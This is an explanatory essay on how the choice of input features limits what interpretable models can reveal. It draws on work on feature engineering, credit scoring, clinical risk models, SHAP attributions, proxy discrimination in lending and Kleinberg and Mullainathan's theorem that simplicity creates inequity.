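# How the choice of input features limits what an interpretable model can reveal

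## What input features are and how they limit a readable model

An input feature is one variable that a predictive model receives about a case, such as a borrower's age, the number of late payments on file, or whether a patient has asthma. Lenders, hospitals and welfare agencies use these models to estimate the chance of a default, a death or a fraudulent claim. Some of the models are too complicated for anyone to follow, while others are interpretable, meaning that a person can read their workings directly. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models wherever possible.

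A person can read an interpretable model only in terms of its features, which someone chose. The set of features a model may use is its feature vocabulary. If a credit model's vocabulary includes the number of a borrower's late payments but not their dates, reading the model cannot reveal how the dates would have affected the score. People disagree about how much this limit matters in practice and what to do about it.

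### From a raw record to a row of features

A lender's file on a borrower is a long list of dated payments, balances and applications. The usual models need the same fixed set of values for every borrower, so a developer has to write rules that turn each file into those values.

Choosing input features already involves judgement. In *The Input Fallacy*, a law article on how algorithms price credit, Gillis (2022) points out that a lender who wants to use "income" has to define it. The lender must decide whether gifts from relatives and public assistance count, and which documents prove a transfer. Two lenders could decide differently and both label the feature "income" in their models.

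Developers build features by counting and combining raw data. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for screening reports of child abuse that used more than 400 hand-made features. The screeners had more data than they could take in, and the paper suggests adding up referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total. Similarly, for online courses, developers combine hours of video watched and homework attempts into a feature called "participation".

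Binning replaces a number with the range it falls in, for example age 34 with "30 to 39". A developer can set the edges with a formula or choose values that are meaningful in the field. Cutting the elevation of forest plots into equal widths produces a bin from 2,525 to 3,192 metres, whereas ecologists would cut it at the boundaries between zones such as foothills and subalpine forest. The child-welfare screeners relied on age bins that matched stages of development (infant, toddler, teenager). Credit scorecards often replace each bin with its weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the share of all good payers who fall in the bin divided by the share of all bad payers who do.

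Many models accept only numbers, so categories such as type of employment need encoding. One-hot encoding gives each category its own yes/no column. Missing values also need filling in, often with an average, and a reader can't tell the filled-in values from real ones unless someone flags them.

All of this is routine, and much of it makes models more accurate, but it doesn't always make them easier to read. In *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues (2021) estimated household income for social programmes from data such as education and assets, because reliable income data are scarce in much of the developing world. They found that engineered variables such as logarithms and entropies improve accuracy but are unsuitable for explaining an estimate to people.

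### What makes a model readable

Researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability, but according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), they broadly accept that regressions, scoring systems, rules and decision trees are comprehensible when small.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results: score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ. The coefficient β₁ is the change in the score when x₁ rises by one and the other features stay the same. A scorecard is a linear model with small whole-number coefficients, so a clerk or a doctor can do the sum by hand. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnea, a disorder of breathing during sleep. It gives 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, and another 2 if the index is at least 40. It subtracts 6 for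 being female. A total above 1 is a positive screen.

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions in which each path ends with a prediction. A rule list is a decision tree in which each rule either gives a prediction or leads to the next rule. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) cites a list of seven rules for predicting stroke. Researchers derived the list from the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, and it is short enough for a doctor to work through mentally.

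Generalized additive models are more flexible. They have the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

where E[y] is the expected outcome, g is a fixed function that puts it on a suitable scale, and each fⱼ is a curve for a single feature. The reader looks at one curve at a time: how risk changes with age, then how it changes with blood pressure. If age arrives already binned, the curve for age turns into a flight of steps.

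*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) warns that even in these models, the apparent effects of features can be unstable when the features are correlated. But the models' readability depends more on the feature names, because every part a person can read is labeled with one. *xMICD* (2026), a paper on representing medical diagnosis codes, points out that even a linear regression is hard to interpret when its inputs lack clear meaning. When Zytek and colleagues ran user studies with the child-welfare screeners, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, even though people had picked them by hand and described them in ordinary English.

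### Why no coefficient can show what the features leave out

Let x be the raw record, φ the feature map (the rule that turns a record into feature values) and f the model, so the output is f(φ(x)). If two records x and x′ have φ(x) = φ(x′), then f(φ(x)) = f(φ(x′)), because f receives the same input both times. This is true whether f is a simple scorecard or a complex neural network.

A model cannot restore a difference between inputs that φ has erased, and it has no coefficient for that difference. For example, the sleep apnea card gives a man of 60 and a man of 85 the same 4 points for "60 or over", so nobody can learn from the card whether risk keeps rising after 60. If φ preserves a difference but a linear model ignores it, the reader can see that the coefficient is zero.

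Credit offers a sharper case. Suppose Ana and Ben each have three late payments in the past six years. Ana's all date from around five years ago. Ben's are from this spring, the latest of them this month. Cleo has a single late payment, five years old. One lender scores people as 700 minus 20 for each late payment; another uses 580 plus 1 for each month since the last late payment. (The numbers are invented.)

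| Borrower | Late payments in six years | Months since last late payment | Score from the count | Score from the months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 60 | 640 | 640 |
| Ben | 3 | 0 | 640 | 580 |
| Cleo | 1 | 60 | 680 | 640 |

Both models have one feature and one coefficient, so they are equally readable. A reader of the count model will conclude that each late payment lowers the score by 20 points and that old late payments matter as much as recent ones. A reader of the other model will conclude that borrowers regain one point a month and that the number of late payments doesn't matter. Both have read the models correctly, but the lender didn't discover from borrowers' data that old and recent late payments matter equally. The count model would treat them equally whatever the data.

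A model with both features would distinguish all three people, but it would still treat a payment three days late the same as one ninety days late. Any short list of features makes some different cases look identical. To some extent this is intended, since a model is readable partly because it ignores most of the file.

Merging borrowers like Ana and Ben hides the difference in their risk. Suppose borrowers with three late payments split evenly into people like Ana, of whom 4% default, and people like Ben, of whom 16% do. If a model has only the count, its best prediction is 10% for all of them. This overestimates Ana's risk because it groups her with borrowers like Ben. But 10% is right on average, so comparing predicted and actual default rates at each score won't reveal the error. Someone would have to go back to the dates of the late payments to find it.

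Giving two cases the same feature values is harmless when both call for the same decision. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) apply this idea to software agents and argue that two situations should have different feature values if the best action differs between them. They take the idea from state abstraction, which groups situations so that an agent treats all those in a group as the same.

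Most work on learning readable models doesn't address this problem. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning medical scores optimise over fixed feature encodings, so they search for f and take φ as given. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes one partial exception, a method by Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio that chooses the bin edges and the points together, though someone still has to supply the quantities to be binned.

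### Other ways a vocabulary can mislead

A vocabulary can also contain a feature that carries more information than its name suggests. In a well-known case that Murdoch and colleagues retell, researchers fitted an additive model with 46 features to data from 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. In the fitted model, having asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the data had all received aggressive care, which had worked. The feature "asthma" therefore stood for both asthma and the treatment that came with it, and a hospital that used the model to set priorities would have given asthma patients lower priority.

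The researchers caught this because they could read the model, which is a point in favour of readable models. But they also had to know already that asthma is dangerous. In the child-welfare model, the feature "parents missing date of birth" significantly lowered the predicted risk to a child. One expert couldn't imagine why a missing date of birth would be protective, and there was no established answer to check it against.

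Such extra information becomes a legal matter when it concerns a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. In American lending, these include race, religion, sex, marital status and age. A proxy is a permitted feature, or a combination of them, that carries information about a protected attribute. The usual example is the zip code, which helps predict race in the United States. Gillis notes that zip codes probably also contain information about default risk, for instance through local house prices, and that in most cases nobody can separate this from the information about race. Proxy capacity is how well a feature predicts the protected attribute, and proxy use is how much the feature also affects the model's output. If a model gives zip code a coefficient of zero, the zip code still has proxy capacity but no proxy use.

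Writing the same quantity in another form can also cause trouble. Replacing income with its logarithm keeps different incomes distinct, and a model free to take any shape could undo the change, but a linear model can't. If the input is income, every extra thousand dollars changes the score by the same number of points. If the input is the logarithm, every doubling of income does. Much of the influence of φ's form therefore comes from requiring f to be simple, so that requirement doesn't remove the problem of choosing features.

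Form also affects attributions. An attribution is a number for how much one feature contributed to one prediction, and people mostly use attributions to explain models that are too complicated to read. LIME, a common method, alters a record slightly many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. SHAP, the most widely adopted, uses a rule from game theory for dividing up a shared payoff. With two features, let v(1) be the model's expected output when only the first feature's value is known, v(2) the same for the second, v(1,2) the output when both are known and v(0) the average output when neither is. The attribution to the first feature is then

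½[v(1) − v(0)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)],

the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds once the other is in place. The two features' attributions sum to the difference between this prediction and the average one. A scorecard needs none of this, since its points are already on the page.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, held a model of people's incomes fixed and changed only how one person's age was represented. With age as a plain number, its attribution had a size of 0.99 and ranked first among the features. When they binned age into 12 equal ranges and used the median age in each, its attribution fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth. In some cases, age moved by as many as 20 places. Binning merges nearby ages, so this isn't a pure change of form. One-hot encoding comes closer. It can turn smoking into two columns,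 "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no", which hold the same fact, and an explanation may credit both or only one.

### Three views of what to do

Zytek and colleagues hold that a model's transparency comes from well-chosen features, which its users recognise and can reason about. Gillis argues that regulators should test a lending model's outcomes instead of its inputs, because a flexible algorithm can infer race from the features that remain after the obvious ones are removed. Raman and colleagues propose that, for software agents, an algorithm should choose the features and keep those that separate cases calling for different decisions.

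The three views disagree about whether the features build assumptions into a model before anyone fits it, whether people can find proxies among the features by inspecting them, and whether people who read a model in familiar terms understand it better or only feel that they do.

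## The view that well-chosen features make a model transparent

Zytek and colleagues hold that models "are only as interpretable as their features". They reached this view while building prediction tools for social workers, surgeons, course instructors, security analysts and satellite operators. In all five fields, confusion about the features was a major obstacle to using the model. On this view, someone who wants a transparent model should put serious work into its features.

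Supporters usually add that a simple model with good features loses little accuracy, because the features already capture patterns that a complicated model would otherwise have to learn. Evidence that a model predicts accurately isn't automatically evidence that readers can understand it, and the reverse is also true.

### What developers need and what decision makers need

Researchers often call a feature interpretable if a person designed it or its name is in plain language. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found that only 30 defined the term even briefly and only one measured interpretability with a user study. They propose a list of separate properties instead of a single definition.

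| Property | Who mainly needs it | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Developers | The feature correlates with the outcome | Horsepower |
| Model-compatible | Developers | The model can accept the format | "Color is blue: true", for a model that can't take color names |
| Model-ready | Developers | The feature has the exact form the model had in training | Normalized horsepower |
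| Readable | Decision makers | The name has no unfamiliar codes | "Mother is missing date of birth", not "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | Decision makers | The wording is what users would naturally say | "The child has no siblings", not "the child has siblings: false" |
| Understandable | Decision makers | The feature is a real-world quantity that users can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
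| Meaningful | Both | Users have reason to think it bears on the outcome | Horsepower, but not the car's color |
| Abstract concept | Both | Experts combine several measurements into a familiar idea | "Achievement", from test and homework grades |
| Trackable | Both | Users can trace the value to the raw data | Mean heart rate, shown with the original recording |
| Simulatable | Both | Users could recompute the value themselves | "Total miles travelled per year", but not "yearly miles travelled", which could be a trend |

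The two groups' needs often conflict. Normalized horsepower works well in a model, but a driver can't reason about it. Color is easy to understand, but many models can't use it until someone encodes it.

A feature can also be predictive without being meaningful. A car's color, for example, would predict its speed if fast cars happened to come in similar colors. The child-welfare screeners doubted features about a family's food aid because these seemed unrelated to the risk to the child. Whether a feature is meaningful depends partly on what users already believe. A model limited to meaningful features may therefore miss a real pattern that nobody expected, a drawback Zytek and colleagues acknowledge.

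### What users asked for in practice

The child-welfare project is the best documented of the five. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a Colorado county where teams of screeners spend five to ten minutes on each report of possible abuse before deciding whether to investigate. A linear model with 461 features estimated how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years, and the screeners saw this estimate as a score from 1 to 20.

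The score is a weighted sum, one of the simplest kinds of model. Even so, when 19 screeners tried it on past cases, they tended to disregard it if it contradicted their own judgement, and one team wished they knew "how we got to the score".

The researchers then built a display showing how much each feature had contributed. Thirteen screeners used it in 73 case analyses and called it helpful in 91.8% of them, though this doesn't measure whether they understood the model correctly. The screeners complained that the display listed too many features, many with weights at or near zero. The researchers cut the default list to ten.

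Overlapping features caused a subtler problem. The model had the child's age as a number and yes/no features for age ranges, such as "child is less than 1 year old". An age range could contribute a lot to the score while "age of child" contributed almost nothing. A screener who looked only at "age of child" would have read that line correctly but wrongly concluded that age barely affected the score. The researchers merged the overlapping features in the display.

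Users in other fields wanted different kinds of data. Clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery preferred the original heart-rate recordings to summaries of them. Security analysts wanted the network logs behind each feature because they had to investigate particular internet addresses. Education specialists preferred broad aggregates. So whether a set of features is transparent depends on who is using it and for what job.

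In *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022), Zytek says that when the team retrained the child-welfare model using only features that met their definitions, the loss of performance was "almost negligible". The article gives no figures for this loss.

### Why a simple model may be accurate enough

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a separate explanation of a black box can't match it everywhere, since an explanation that did would make the black box unnecessary. A black box is a model that is either secret or too complicated for people to follow. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

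People tolerate this because they expect black boxes to predict better. Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are necessarily more accurate. For data in tables with "naturally meaningful features", very different algorithms often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The large gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and building better features. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by FICO, which told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes.

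Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. The length of the questionnaire also makes errors more likely. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of 130-entry questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

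COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. With a transparent model, they could see that the factor was missing. A readable model can therefore reveal some of what its features leave out, because an expert can notice what is missing from a short list of inputs, though not from the coefficients. It is easier to notice a whole missing factor than a detail lost inside a feature, such as the dates behind a count of late payments.

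Why should accurate simple models exist at all? Rudin's explanation is that a finite dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple ones. Finding them can be hard, and Rudin describes methods that minimise

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model).

With λ = 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

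I find no gap in this argument once good features exist, but it doesn't supply them.

The many near-equal models all use the same feature map. If the inputs were a photograph's raw pixels, probably no short list of rules would do well. The comparisons also date from 2018. Rudin accepts that building good features takes expertise and that many organisations lack the analysts for it, but thinks the effort is worth it when the stakes are high. She suggests forbidding black boxes for certain decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

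Murdoch and colleagues explain that more informative features simplify the relationship a model has to learn, so a simpler model can learn it. Their example is detecting clouds in satellite images of the Arctic, which is difficult because clouds and ice look alike. Researchers explored the images, consulted climate scientists and arrived at three features. A standard statistical classifier using these features matched experts' labels well and remained easy for other climate scientists to check.

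### How far one engineered feature can go

In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022) took this to an extreme by giving a linear model a single feature. They used nine datasets, on subjects including the melting points of compounds, the strength of concrete and the weight of fish.

A program built the features by raising the original variables to various powers or taking their logarithms, then multiplying two to five of the results together. It did this 500,000 times for each split of the data and kept the product that correlated best with the outcome on a separate validation set. The researchers fitted a straight line to that one feature and compared it with random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks trained on all the original variables.

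To test interpolation, they chose the test cases at random, so that similar cases were in the training data. To test extrapolation, they grouped similar cases into clusters and kept whole clusters out of training. They divided the typical prediction error by the standard deviation of the true values, so a score of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average of the test cases.

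| Test | Median error, one-feature linear models | Median error, black boxes | Share of comparisons the black boxes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% |
| Extrapolation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 60% |

The linear models were nearly as accurate as the black boxes in extrapolation, mostly because the black boxes got so much worse. With errors around 0.8, neither kind of model was much better than guessing the average. Results also varied a lot between datasets, and the linear models were almost always better at extrapolating fish weight and heat capacity. The researchers left the black boxes on default settings because tuning often improves interpolation but worsens extrapolation. The study is therefore good evidence that a readable model may sacrifice little accuracy when new cases differ from old ones, but weak evidence that such models extrapolate well.

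It also shows where the complexity went. The best feature for the strength of concrete was

cement^½ × days^¼ ÷ (fine aggregate^½ × water^1.5).

An engineer can see from this that more cement and greater age go with stronger concrete, and more water with weaker concrete. The best feature for melting points is much harder to interpret. Its numerator is the logarithm of the elements' most common column in the periodic table times the square root of the range of their melting points. Its denominator contains powers of a valence count and a crystal-symmetry number. The model that uses this feature has only a slope and an intercept, but few readers could say what the slope means.

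### What the asthma feature made visible

The pneumonia model, in which asthma patients seemed safer because they had received aggressive care, has a longer history. It began in the mid-1990s, when a large project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), recount that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.)

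Another method in the project produced readable rules, including the asthma pattern. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned it too. The team knew how to correct that pattern but couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, the networks might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they had received especially aggressive care. So the team chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

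Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to one of the project's datasets, adding ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the readable model performed no worse here. Its AUC fell by about 0.01 when age and other measurements were grouped into ranges chosen by medical experts.

The asthma pattern appeared again, and this time a doctor could delete the term or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk in the curves, possibly for the same reason. The heart-rate curve looked strange because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Nobody had a rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the dataset coded normal rates as zero.

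Caruana (2022) has since pointed out that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually get, and asthma patients die less often with that care. The model is dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

What would anyone have seen if asthma hadn't been among the inputs? Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining changes the curves of the features correlated with it. In an ordinary linear regression, the change is easy to work out. Suppose asthma has a weight of a and wheezing a weight of b, and the share of patients with asthma is higher by d among those who wheeze. If these are the only two features, dropping asthma changes the weight of wheezing from b to

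b + a × d.

If a = −0.4, b = 0.2 and d = 0.5 (invented numbers), the weight of wheezing becomes 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. A reader would conclude that wheezing makes no difference, which might be a little surprising but wouldn't alarm anyone. The model would still give patients with asthma a risk that was too low for deciding on admission, because the data would still reflect the intensive care they had received, and there would be no asthma term to correct.

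Deleting the asthma term after fitting is different from never including it. When asthma is in the model during fitting, its term absorbs much of the effect of the extra care, and deleting that term leaves the other curves unchanged. So a developer who leaves a troublesome feature out from the start may lose the best chance to see the problem and fix it.

### Lipton's objection

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questions whether linear models are as readable as people think. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand how the training procedure behaves, for example that it always reaches the same solution.

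Linear models do well on algorithmic transparency, but they are no longer simulatable when they have too many features, or decomposable when the features are heavily engineered. Neural networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, so their inputs may be easier to understand. In work on clinical time series by Lipton and others, linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only by giving up decomposability.

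This objection shares Zytek and colleagues' premise that inputs have to make sense, but uses it against the models their view seems to favour. The melting-point feature is a good example of Lipton's point. But the objection is weaker than it first looks, because understanding a network's inputs doesn't explain how the network combines them, and some raw inputs, such as single pixels, mean little on their own.

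Lipton also observes that weights can change with the choice of features. Flu vaccination might appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Murdoch and colleagues describe a real dispute of this kind in a lawsuit over admissions to Harvard. Harvard's researchers had fitted a model in which being Asian and not low-income had a coefficient of −0.418, a statistically significant disadvantage. Harvard's expert accounted for certain other variables and found no significant effect. The features had plain names, but this did not help settle which model to believe.

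### Translating features back for the reader

One reply to Lipton is that the model and the reader don't need to use the same features. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents software that computes an explanation in the model's features and then converts it into terms the reader knows. In its example, an estate agent wants to know why a model predicted a certain house price for a block in California. The ordinary explanation lists map coordinates, a yes/no column for being near the bay and a median income of 1.23. The translated one gives the neighbourhood as San Bruno, the location as near the bay and the median income as $34,231.

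Some of these translations lose nothing. If a developer rescales income x to z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation, then a linear model's contribution βz equals (β/σ)(x − μ), so the contribution is the same whether the screen shows income as a rescaled value such as 1.23 or in dollars. Similarly, adding up the contributions of all the yes/no columns for one category leaves the total unchanged.

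Replacing coordinates with a neighbourhood loses detail. Two blocks in San Bruno can have different coordinates and so different contributions from location, but the reader would see "San Bruno" next to two different numbers. Products such as the concrete feature are even harder to replace, because dividing one contribution among cement, water and age requires an additional rule, such as SHAP's.

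Translation also cannot restore what the feature map discarded. Software can show a clinician the full heart-rate recording beside the average that the model received. A clinician who notices an irregular beat in the recording would naturally assume that it affected the model's output, but the model received only the average. The reply is therefore a good one for rescaling and encoding, but much weaker for the heavy engineering that worried Lipton.

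Developers can also use a translated vocabulary to deliberately hide how a model works. In an example from Zytek and colleagues, a model raises a person's predicted risk of reoffending if the person is black, and its developer groups race with other features under the heading "socioeconomic factors". The resulting explanation uses only familiar words but doesn't show the effect of race.

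## The view that outcomes should be judged instead of inputs

Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that controlling a model's inputs prevents discrimination, and she wants regulators to test the outputs. She is more worried about lenders who hide nothing than about developers who deliberately hide race under a label like "socioeconomic factors". In 2019, Goldman Sachs faced a complaint that it had given a man a credit line twenty times higher than his wife's. The bank answered that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gillis argues that such an answer can be accurate without ruling out discrimination, because the remaining features may contain the same information.

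American fair-lending law has traditionally recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harms a protected group without a good enough business reason. A disparate impact case starts with a gap in outcomes, but the plaintiff must also identify the policy that caused it, and the lender can then defend that policy, so the argument soon returns to inputs.

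Gillis thinks judging inputs was workable when lenders used a few variables and loan officers set the final terms. A machine-learning algorithm, however, uses whatever correlates with default. The type of phone a borrower owns may help predict default, but buying a different phone wouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, and nobody can say for certain what the type of phone is a proxy for.

### The simulated lender

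Gillis illustrates the problem with a hypothetical mortgage lender. She based the lender on data that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected about mortgage applications from 1990. The data cover roughly 3,000 applications, with more than 40 variables on each borrower's finances, credit history and loan. They are old but unusually detailed, and they include race, sex, age and marital status.

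The loan application data show whether a lender approved each application but not whether the borrower repaid, so Gillis had to simulate the defaults. She fitted a logistic regression that predicts the lender's decision from about fifty characteristics, excluding race and ethnicity. She treated applicants whom lenders were likely to reject as likely to default, and scaled the probabilities so that the default rate among approved borrowers matched a published one. She then used these probabilities to randomly assign each person a default or a repayment.

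The imaginary lender trains a random forest on 2,000 borrowers and applies it to a separate sample of 2,000. The lender charges higher interest rates to borrowers with higher predicted risk, so a gap in predicted risk between two groups is also a gap in the rates they pay.

The simulated defaults are derived from lenders' decisions in 1990, and Gillis warns against reading them as real defaults. If lenders wrongly rejected some applicants, the simulation counts those people as risky. It can show how a model responds to restricted inputs, but not how large price gaps are in the real market. Gillis presents the gaps in graphs and doesn't give numbers.

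### What restricting the inputs did to the price gap

When Gillis left out race, the model still rated white borrowers as less risky overall than minority borrowers. She also measured how much the data contained about two other protected attributes by predicting each from the remaining variables. The AUC, which is 0.5 for predictions no better than chance, was 0.84 for age (recorded as above or below the local median) and 0.90 for marital status.

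These AUCs show that a model could recover a borrower's age, but not that it did so to set the price. The racial gap doesn't prove that the model used a proxy for race either, because the groups may differ in income or debt, which help predict default regardless of race. But the results do show that after a column is deleted, a model can still recover the attribute and prices can still differ between groups.

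Leaving out race can widen the gap in predicted risk between groups. Gillis shows this with a simpler simulation in which ability is equally common in all groups and able people default less often. The lender can't observe ability, only whether someone went to college, and colleges discriminate against minority applicants. A regression without race gives college attendance the same weight for everyone, so it overestimates the risk of able minority borrowers whom colleges turned away. When Gillis added race, the two groups' predicted risks moved closer together. She doesn't claim that this always happens, and thinks it unlikely when the attribute itself is relevant to default, as age may be.

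Next, Gillis removed both race and the ten variables that correlated most strongly with it. The gap between the groups' median risks shrank but did not close. It shrank partly because a model with fewer variables has less information and so gives everyone more similar predictions. She attributes the remaining gap to combinations of variables, which checking one variable at a time misses.

People's hunches about proxies may also be wrong. Gillis reports that ordinary mortgage variables predicted whether a borrower was Black more accurately than zip codes did. Her text gives zip codes the higher AUC, 0.86 compared with 0.79 for the mortgage variables, but she describes the mortgage variables' accuracy curve as higher almost throughout, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

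Gillis's last restriction let the model use only a short list of approved inputs, including income, the debt-to-income ratio and some characteristics of the loan. Predictions bunched around the average and became less accurate. She discusses this loss of accuracy but not how the gap changed, though she points out that traditional variables can still act as proxies. She also fears that such lists would shut out people with little credit history. In 2010, 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had one too thin or too old to score. Records of rent payments could help some of them, but a list of traditional inputs would leave those records out.

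### Why Gillis would test outcomes

Adding more data can widen or narrow the price gap. Some features record real disadvantages, such as the low pay of a woman whose employer underpays her, which leaves her less money for repayments. Gillis calls these "biased world" inputs, and a flexible model that uses more of them may widen the gap. Other features, such as a credit score that ignores rent, measure people badly. Adding better features can reduce a model's reliance on the bad measurement and so narrow the gap. Nobody can tell from the list of inputs which effect will be larger, so Gillis concludes that someone has to run the model and check the gap.

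In her proposal, the lender chooses its inputs and algorithm. A regulator applies the resulting pricing rule to a set of hypothetical borrowers, possibly a set the lender has never seen, and examines the prices. The regulator can do this before any real customer pays those prices. It then decides whether the price gaps amount to discrimination.

One way to decide is to compare borrowers who are "similarly situated". Let S be the characteristics that the regulator accepts as fair grounds for charging different prices. The gap is

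E[price | S, minority] − E[price | S, white],

the difference in average price between minority and white borrowers who match on S. If S is empty, this is the raw gap. If S contains every feature the model receives, the gap is zero for any model that leaves out race, because two people with the same features pay the same price. The result therefore depends heavily on S. Gillis acknowledges that choosing S means deciding whom lenders *should* treat alike, which data can't settle.

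Unlike a list of approved inputs, this approach lets a lender use features outside S, such as rent payments, as long as they don't create too large a gap among people who match on S.

A regulator could also compare a new model with an older one. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published such a comparison in 2019 for the online lender Upstart. By Upstart's analysis, its model approved 27% more applicants than a hypothetical traditional model, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower. These figures cover all applicants, so they suggest wider access to credit but don't show whether the gap between groups shrank.

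### The theorem that simplicity creates inequity

Gillis's case against short lists of inputs is based on a simulation and on who might lose access to credit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved a related result mathematically in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*.

They consider a college, employer or lender that ranks applicants and admits them from the top down. An applicant with features z has a true quality q(z), which doesn't depend on group. Group D is disadvantaged relative to group A in that fewer of its members have the features that go with high quality. Formally, if q(z) > q(z′), then

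A(z)/D(z) > A(z′)/D(z′),

where A(z) and D(z) are the shares of the population that have features z and belong to each group.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan define a simple model as one that sorts people into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some features and ignores the rest, and the model gives everyone in a cell the cell's average quality. Short decision trees and models that keep only a few variables both work this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a model by its efficiency, which is the average quality of the people it admits, and its equity, which is the share of those people who come from group D.

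They prove that for every simple model that merges people of different quality, another model exists that does at least as well on efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and better on both at some rate. They also prove that if a simple model ignores group membership, splitting its cells by group makes it more efficient and less equitable.

Suppose high scorers on a test succeed with probability 0.8 and low scorers with probability 0.4, whatever their group. In group A, 60% are high scorers; in group D, 30% are. Anyone who knows an applicant's score learns nothing more from the group. Now merge the two levels, so that the model no longer distinguishes high from low scorers. The average chance of success is

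- group A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64
- group D: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Group membership alone now predicts success, which it did not do before. This gives someone who wants to admit successful people a reason to prefer group A.

To see what this does to admissions, suppose 100 people from each group apply for 100 places.

| Rule | Expected successes | Places for group D |
|---|---|---|
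| Merge the scores and draw lots | 58 | 50 |
| Merge the scores and prefer group A | 64 | 0 |
| Use the scores and ignore group | 76 | 36 |
| Admit high scorers from group D, then draw lots for the rest | 62 | 59 |

Admitting group D's high scorers first beats the plain lottery on both measures, as the theorem guarantees. But it admits high scorers from D ahead of equally good ones from A. In this example, no rule that ignores group can beat the lottery on both measures. Two thirds of the high scorers come from group A, so a rule that picks more high scorers also picks fewer people from D. Restoring only the scores raises the number of successes but gives group D 14 fewer places.

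The theorem therefore means that a better rule exists, but that rule may have to use group membership, so swapping a simple model for a complicated one won't necessarily help the disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend allowing this in their analysis partly because institutions may lawfully consider some kinds of group membership, such as coming from a deprived area, though American lenders may not lawfully consider race.

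Their result about incentives is the more troubling one for readable models. A lender that groups applicants together and may not use race still gains accuracy from any permitted feature that predicts race, even if that feature is otherwise unrelated to default. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Strong writers from poorly funded schools can then no longer show their ability, which gives the college a reason to mark down everyone from those schools. They also cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks to job applicants grew significantly after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers used race to guess who had a record.

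The theorem doesn't give the size of the harm. The two groups' averages within a cell can't differ by more than the cell's range of true quality, so merging nearly identical people creates little incentive to use group membership. The theorem also doesn't directly cover scorecards, which assign each cell a sum of points rather than its average. But the incentive can arise whenever a feature map, even in a complicated model, discards something that predicts the outcome and is less common in one group.

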